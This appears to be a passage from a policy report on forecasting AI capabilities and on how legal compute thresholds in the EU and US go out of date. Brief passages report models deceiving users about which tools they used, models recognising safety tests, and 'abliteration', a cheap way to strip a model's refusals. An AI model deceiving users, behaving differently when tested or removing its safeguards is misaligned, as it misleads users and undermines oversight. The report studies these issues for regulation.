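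Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the *AI 2027* scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. One possible reason is that some of the problems are close to unsolvable. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a curve that rises to 100% will be too high near the top.

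Except near that ceiling, every forecast was too low. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and hacking exercises, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. A trend line fitted to models released before such training became common would miss the change.

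The researchers also predicted when the best setups would reach 90% on Cybench. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A summary of Anthropic's tests titled *Cybench* lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* dates its release to February 5, 2026, two months before the interval begins. But Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 exercises, so a perfect score guarantees just 87.5% on the full set. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) also disagrees with the summary, reporting that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 attempts per exercise and that it was Claude Mythos Preview that solved every exercise on the first attempt. Even by that account, models reached 90% by May 2026, at least six months before the central estimate.

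### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the problem of a maximum score by measuring how long a task models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

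probability of success = σ(s × (log H − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and s sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long an agent can work alone.

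In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over 18 months, the slower rate gives growth of 2^(18/7), or about 6-fold, and the faster one gives 2^(18/3.6), or 32-fold. A regulator who used the slower rate while models improved at the faster one would predict less than a fifth of the true horizon after 18 months, and would expect 32-fold growth to take 35 months instead of 18.

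Something like this has happened. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 6 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fourfold.

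Forecasters who knew about the faster recent growth did better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Seven weeks later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Her original guess was close to the 27 hours measured in November. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence of a faster trend.

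*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would matter a lot for a rule that applies once models can do a week's work, though it would hardly affect comparisons between one year and the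 next.

Models can also improve by unequal steps even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best horizons were under half an hour, but it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

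Models' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its trend is therefore a better guide to how fast capabilities are growing than to how much work models can take over.

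### If compute growth slows

The time horizon grew while developers were rapidly increasing compute, so a line based on dates assumes that this will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what would happen if it didn't. Their model starts with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

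C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This can stay steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the result is:

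growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If γ, λ and β are constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, suppose compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth fell to 2.2-fold a year, half the rate on a log scale, the horizon would double every 14 months.

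To check whether γ is constant, the researchers used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each contain models of several sizes trained in much the same way. They plotted time horizon against training compute on log scales. After they gave each combination of model family and test its own baseline, a single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. This rose to 94.9% when they corrected for models trained on inefficient amounts of text. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains seem to shrink for the largest models. The horizons are also approximate, since the researchers inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does.

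They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

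All this depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress is limited by experimental compute, not by researchers' labour. The Llama and Qwen test can't support that assumption, because it was designed to compare models with the same algorithms. If labour matters too, slower compute growth would reduce algorithmic progress less, particularly if AI systems can provide the labour.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October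 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold acceleration from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and progress may slow if the most valuable new algorithms work only in larger training runs. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, compute would be the better predictor during a slowdown because it also drives algorithmic progress. If AI labour can largely replace experiments, a forecast from date would hold up better.

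The dates of 2029 and 2033 probably need revising, because both start from the seven-month doubling trend. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach one working month (about 160 hours) around August 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour before release

Safety behaviour is harder to forecast from a trend. Attacks on Google's Gemma models succeeded slightly less often in the second generation than in the first. Extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted a further fall to about 17% in the third generation, but the actual rate was about twice that.

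Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that makes no use of a trend:

1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it used. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast.
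4. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

When a problem's rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some problems are always much more common than others, so last year's rates would probably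 correlate well with this year's too.

The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially and on only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't pick the better method for each category.

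The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error for any problem would have been about 2.5-fold.

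Simulating conversations reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from ordinary safety and capability tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Simulations are still likely to miss very rare disasters. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

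Outsiders can make similar forecasts from public data, but less accurately. When 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were used instead of OpenAI's own data, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public-data forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

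Elo ratings and scores on other benchmarks seem to predict a model's scores better than its release date or training compute. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests on all 38 older models, the typical error was 0.146 for predictions from release date, 0.102 from compute, 0.080 from Elo ratings and 0.068 from the principal component of other benchmark scores.

The comparison is less direct for unsafe behaviour because Williams and colleagues didn't include a forecast from date or compute. Such a forecast would need a separate trend for each of the 20 problems, fitted to only a few releases. It would also miss changes after release. The typical variation in misbehaviour rates during a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's instructions.

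These simulations require an existing model. Developers can run them in the weeks before a release, but a government planning its testing capacity for 2028 has to rely on trends based on release date and training compute.

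## How quickly do compute thresholds in law go out of date?

A compute threshold can go badly out of date within two or three years. The European Union chose its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Since then, the compute needed for a given capability has probably fallen at least threefold a year, so a new model can match the models lawmakers had in mind while staying below the threshold. The largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year, so the threshold covers a growing number of models far behind the frontier.

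### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model gets this status if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. To contest this presumption, a developer would have to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

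According to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties start at 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer also has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

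In July 2026, the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, but didn't change Article 51 or its 10^25 figure, according to the regulation reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The Commission can still change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't have to go through the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, have three months to object to such an act, and either can extend that period by another three.

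California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

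New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended it, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement starts in January 2027, and the amendment changed the definition of a large developer from one based on compute to one based on revenue.

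Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which developers had to report to the US federal government. The government has since revoked the order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second trigger, for cloud companies that hosted clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

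### How far a fixed line slips

Suppose that a capability needed 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, and that the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, it needs:

compute needed = 10^25 / r^t

The table applies this over three years to four estimates of r: the usual estimate of 3, Ho's best guess of 10, and the median (16) and weighted average (60) from MIRI's study. The last column shows how long the training would take on a single Nvidia B200 chip at 30% of its peak speed, an assumption taken from the developers of the models in *Thomson* (2026).

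| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in late 2026 (FLOP) | Time for a tenfold fall | Training time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months | 17 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | 19 hours |

At the threefold rate, a new model with this capability would fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk but would still be subject to the basic duties that start at 10^23 FLOP. At the other three rates, it would fall below both thresholds.

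The last two rows are not believable as forecasts. The last implies that anyone with a single chip could match a 2023 frontier model with less than a day of training. Nanochat, the $73 model that only matches GPT-2, is a better guide to what so little computing can achieve.

These rates shouldn't be extended over three years, because they are based on only a few models at each score and errors in a yearly rate compound. The estimates of 3 and 60 differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three.

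The fast rates also depend partly on distillation. A developer can save a lot of compute by copying a stronger model, but it can't expect to save as much every year by copying the same abilities into ever smaller models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods help less in small training runs, the rate would also slow as the compute needed fell.

The faster rates are more useful over a few months, for instance to estimate how soon a smaller company could match a newly released model. Over three years, the threefold rate is a safer assumption, and even that leaves the EU's threshold 27 times too high for the capability it originally covered. *The Closing Window* warns that compute thresholds would eventually become unworkable if progress continued, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the 60-fold rate had held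 since 2023, a single card would already be close to enough to train a model as capable as that year's frontier models.

### Capable models below the line, outdated ones above it

A regulator who went by compute alone would make two opposite errors by examining Llama 3.1-405B and missing Qwen 3.5 Flash, a stronger model. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, an equally able model should fit under the threshold after about 15 months. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash 19 months after Meta's model. It is almost certainly below the threshold, because with only about 3 billion active parameters it would have needed about 560 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, some 36 times as many as Meta used.

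A model can be close to the frontier at release and still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek V3 used roughly a third of the threshold compute, counting only its active parameters. A statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in 2025 described both errors, saying that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

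Smaller developers now have large enough compute budgets for this to matter. The larger model in *Thomson* took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers conclude that they don't have to follow the EU's rules on systemic risk, since they would have stayed well below 10^25 FLOP even if their chips had run at full speed throughout. Their budget is slightly more than the 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the first row of the table, so if the threefold rate is right, a team with this budget could match a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, although we can't tell from compute alone whether this team did.

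The number of models above the threshold has also grown quickly. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, released or announced by mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It counts a model and its fine-tunes as one. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule them out. These numbers are rough, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

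Training runs of this size have become routine for the largest companies. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month. Training GPT-4 took about twice as much compute as the EU's threshold, so the same site could do nearly 50 threshold-sized runs a month.

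The higher American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, will have the same problem a little later. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80 models. These counts exclude unannounced models.

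A single compute threshold cannot keep covering only the largest training runs and also keep covering every model as capable as those it originally covered. The first goal would require raising the threshold fivefold a year, from 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, while the second would require lowering it at least threefold a year, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 3,400.

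Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. A capability that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, so a law against catastrophic misuse would need a falling threshold, as *The Closing Window* argues. The EU's aim is different. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. California's legislators also wanted to cover the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

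### The dispute over the EU's figure

Much of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a modest increase could exempt them. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

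The Commission has been reviewing the threshold but has not changed it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal note in which the Commission made the threshold review a priority for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would probably use those criteria to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. If so, it was prioritizing the models that the threshold covers unnecessarily over those that it misses.

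Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The official text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's page on the duties describes it as "currently under review".

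*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would shorten the list considerably at first. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 listed models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be ten times larger in about 17 months, and the Commission would soon face the same question again. The Act has no formula for automatic updates, so each change needs a new delegated act. While Parliament and the Council spend three to six months considering one, the largest training runs could grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

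The threshold has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Just before that date, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October, critics had faulted the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. With so few staff, evaluating outdated models above the threshold leaves less time for capable models below it.

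The Commission could designate efficient models individually based on their capabilities, however much compute they used. Its page on the duties doesn't name any model designated this way.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that the figure was only ever a first filter. A developer can calculate compute from its plans, before the model exists. Article 52 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A capability test can't give that much warning because it needs a trained model.

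California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to aim for definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify, and compute does well on the first two.

The calculation itself is cheap for anyone with access to the developer's records. *Thomson* uses a formula from the EU's guidance:

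C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. In one stage of training, 16 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of that peak, which gives 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer that doesn't know U can set it to 1 to get an upper limit on the compute used.

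Reported compute is harder for outsiders to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the US order set up an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute is accurate, or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are too imprecise to tell whether a model near the threshold is over it. Compute is therefore easy to verify only if a regulator can inspect the records, as the Commission now can.

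A threshold also spares most developers any work. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, more than most universities and small companies can afford. The law allows for mistakes in both directions, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

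*Safetywashing* found a close positive correlation between training compute and hazardous knowledge, which gives this defence some support. But most of that evidence compares models released within a few years of each other, so a filter based on compute needs regular updates. There is much less support for using compute to find badly behaved models.

Critics of compute thresholds point to the reuse of existing models as well as falling compute requirements. SB 53 covers part of this, because a developer has to count the compute for the original training run as well as for its own changes. In the EU, a smaller version of a larger model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did. Distillation is harder to deal with, because the small model's developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher model, and a regulator may not know that distillation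 took place.

Reuse can also make a model more dangerous with almost no compute. *Thomson* lists a trial of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial used eight chips for 15 minutes, or about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is one two-millionth of the EU threshold. Any threshold low enough to cover a change this small would also cover ordinary developers.

Models can also become more capable by using compute when they run, as Qwen3.8 27B does when it reasons before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the AI Act with the revoked US order and found that neither imposes any duty based on this compute. The most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold that the paper discusses covers only training and describes enforcement at the time of use as an unsolved problem. A threshold for compute at the time of use would also give less warning than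 one for training compute, because a developer can't know before release how long its customers will let a model run.

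## How else could a regulator decide which models to examine?

A regulator could adjust the compute threshold over time, measure what a model can do, or write rules for whole companies. The best choice depends on what the regulator is looking for. Training compute and release date help find models with dangerous capabilities, because capability tends to rise with both, but they give little assurance that a model behaves well. Its behavior depends heavily on what its developer rewarded in training.

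### Moving the compute threshold on a schedule

The smallest change would be to write the threshold's future values into the law:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × g^t

If g is above 1, the threshold rises and keeps covering only the largest training runs. This suits a law about new kinds of risk, which would probably appear first in the most capable models. If g is below 1, the threshold falls and keeps covering models with a particular dangerous capability, as *The Closing Window* recommends.

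California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations starting in January 2027 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). A law could instead lower its threshold on a fixed schedule, which would avoid the delay of a review, but lawmakers would have to guess the rate. If the law lowered the threshold threefold a year while the compute needed for the dangerous capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 37 times too high after three years (10/3 cubed).

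The evidence against raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP is now stronger. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A threshold of 10^26 would therefore miss most of a leading developer's recent models, though it might still cover the largest, since the disclosure doesn't apply to every model.

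Another objection to a low threshold is that it would cover too many companies. Anthropic's draft of a federal safety bill treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The investor David Sacks replied that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Training runs are growing so quickly that Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold would come to cover many more companies, and a falling one would cover them sooner.

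### A threshold relative to the frontier

A law could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This threshold would rise automatically as the largest runs grew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, a number that a small office could plan for. The EU already defines systemic risk partly in relative terms.

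The regulator would have to know how large the largest run was, and developers rarely publish that. A company planning a model couldn't be sure whether the law would apply to it, because a competitor might finish a larger run first. Also, if one company used 10^27 FLOP on a mediocre model, the threshold would rise to 10^26 for everyone, and most of this year's Claude models would fall below it.

A regulator could compare models by capability score instead of training compute, so that a run that wasted compute wouldn't distort which models get examined. But any threshold set relative to other models stops covering a dangerous model once enough models surpass it.

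### Counting effective compute

A regulator could set a threshold on effective compute, which counts newer models' better methods as extra training compute. This would take both scale and release date into account. At the usual threefold yearly rate of progress, each year after the reference date would count the same as tripling training compute.

An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill replaced this test with a fixed amount of compute and a training cost above $100 million.

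Pistillo and Villalobos propose corrections for particular ways of saving compute:

- For distillation and other reuse of an existing model, regulators would assume a saving of up to about tenfold. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.
- For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they would assume a saving of 20% to 76%.
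- For computing at the time of use, they estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount usually saves about a hundredfold in training compute.

They acknowledge that these figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. The yearly rate is even less certain, with published estimates ranging from about 3 to 60. A single rate also treats all training compute alike, but Epoch AI points out that the same amount of compute adds more capability at some stages of training than at others, with reasoning training as the main example.

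A regulator would normally have to look at how capable a developer's models turned out to be to judge how efficient the developer's methods are. It would then be simpler to set the threshold on capability.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure of what the main training run achieves, however much compute it took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

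log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pT) / T

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

T is the number of tokens in the test text, p1 is the probability that the model gave to the first token in the text, p2 is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss in scaling laws. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

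The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The test text was computer code, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%.

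Unlike training compute, perplexity already reflects better algorithms and data, so a regulator who used it wouldn't have to guess how fast they improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The plan includes perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

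Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

One is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything a model gains afterwards. Kaplan's evidence includes OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

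| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so a regulator watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between.

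Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

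Losses per token also can't be compared directly between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10, for a total of 220. The second model predicts the file slightly better, despite its higher loss per token. Dividing each total loss by the number of characters in the file would fix this. The companies would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

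Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against relying on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal was slightly different because, by Kaplan's own account, the limits would also use other measurements. A regulator would have good reason to examine a model with a low loss, but little reason to skip one because its loss is high.

### Testing capabilities directly

Kaplan would add measures of what the finished model can do: a general capability score, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator could also run each new model on a few hacking or biology tests and examine any model that scores above a set level.

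The EU's AI Act already allows something like this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
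- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. Three of the others measure scale and two measure how widely people use the model, which affects how much harm a failure could do. The annex's only cut-off is 10,000 business users, so a small developer can't easily work out whether the Commission will designate its model.

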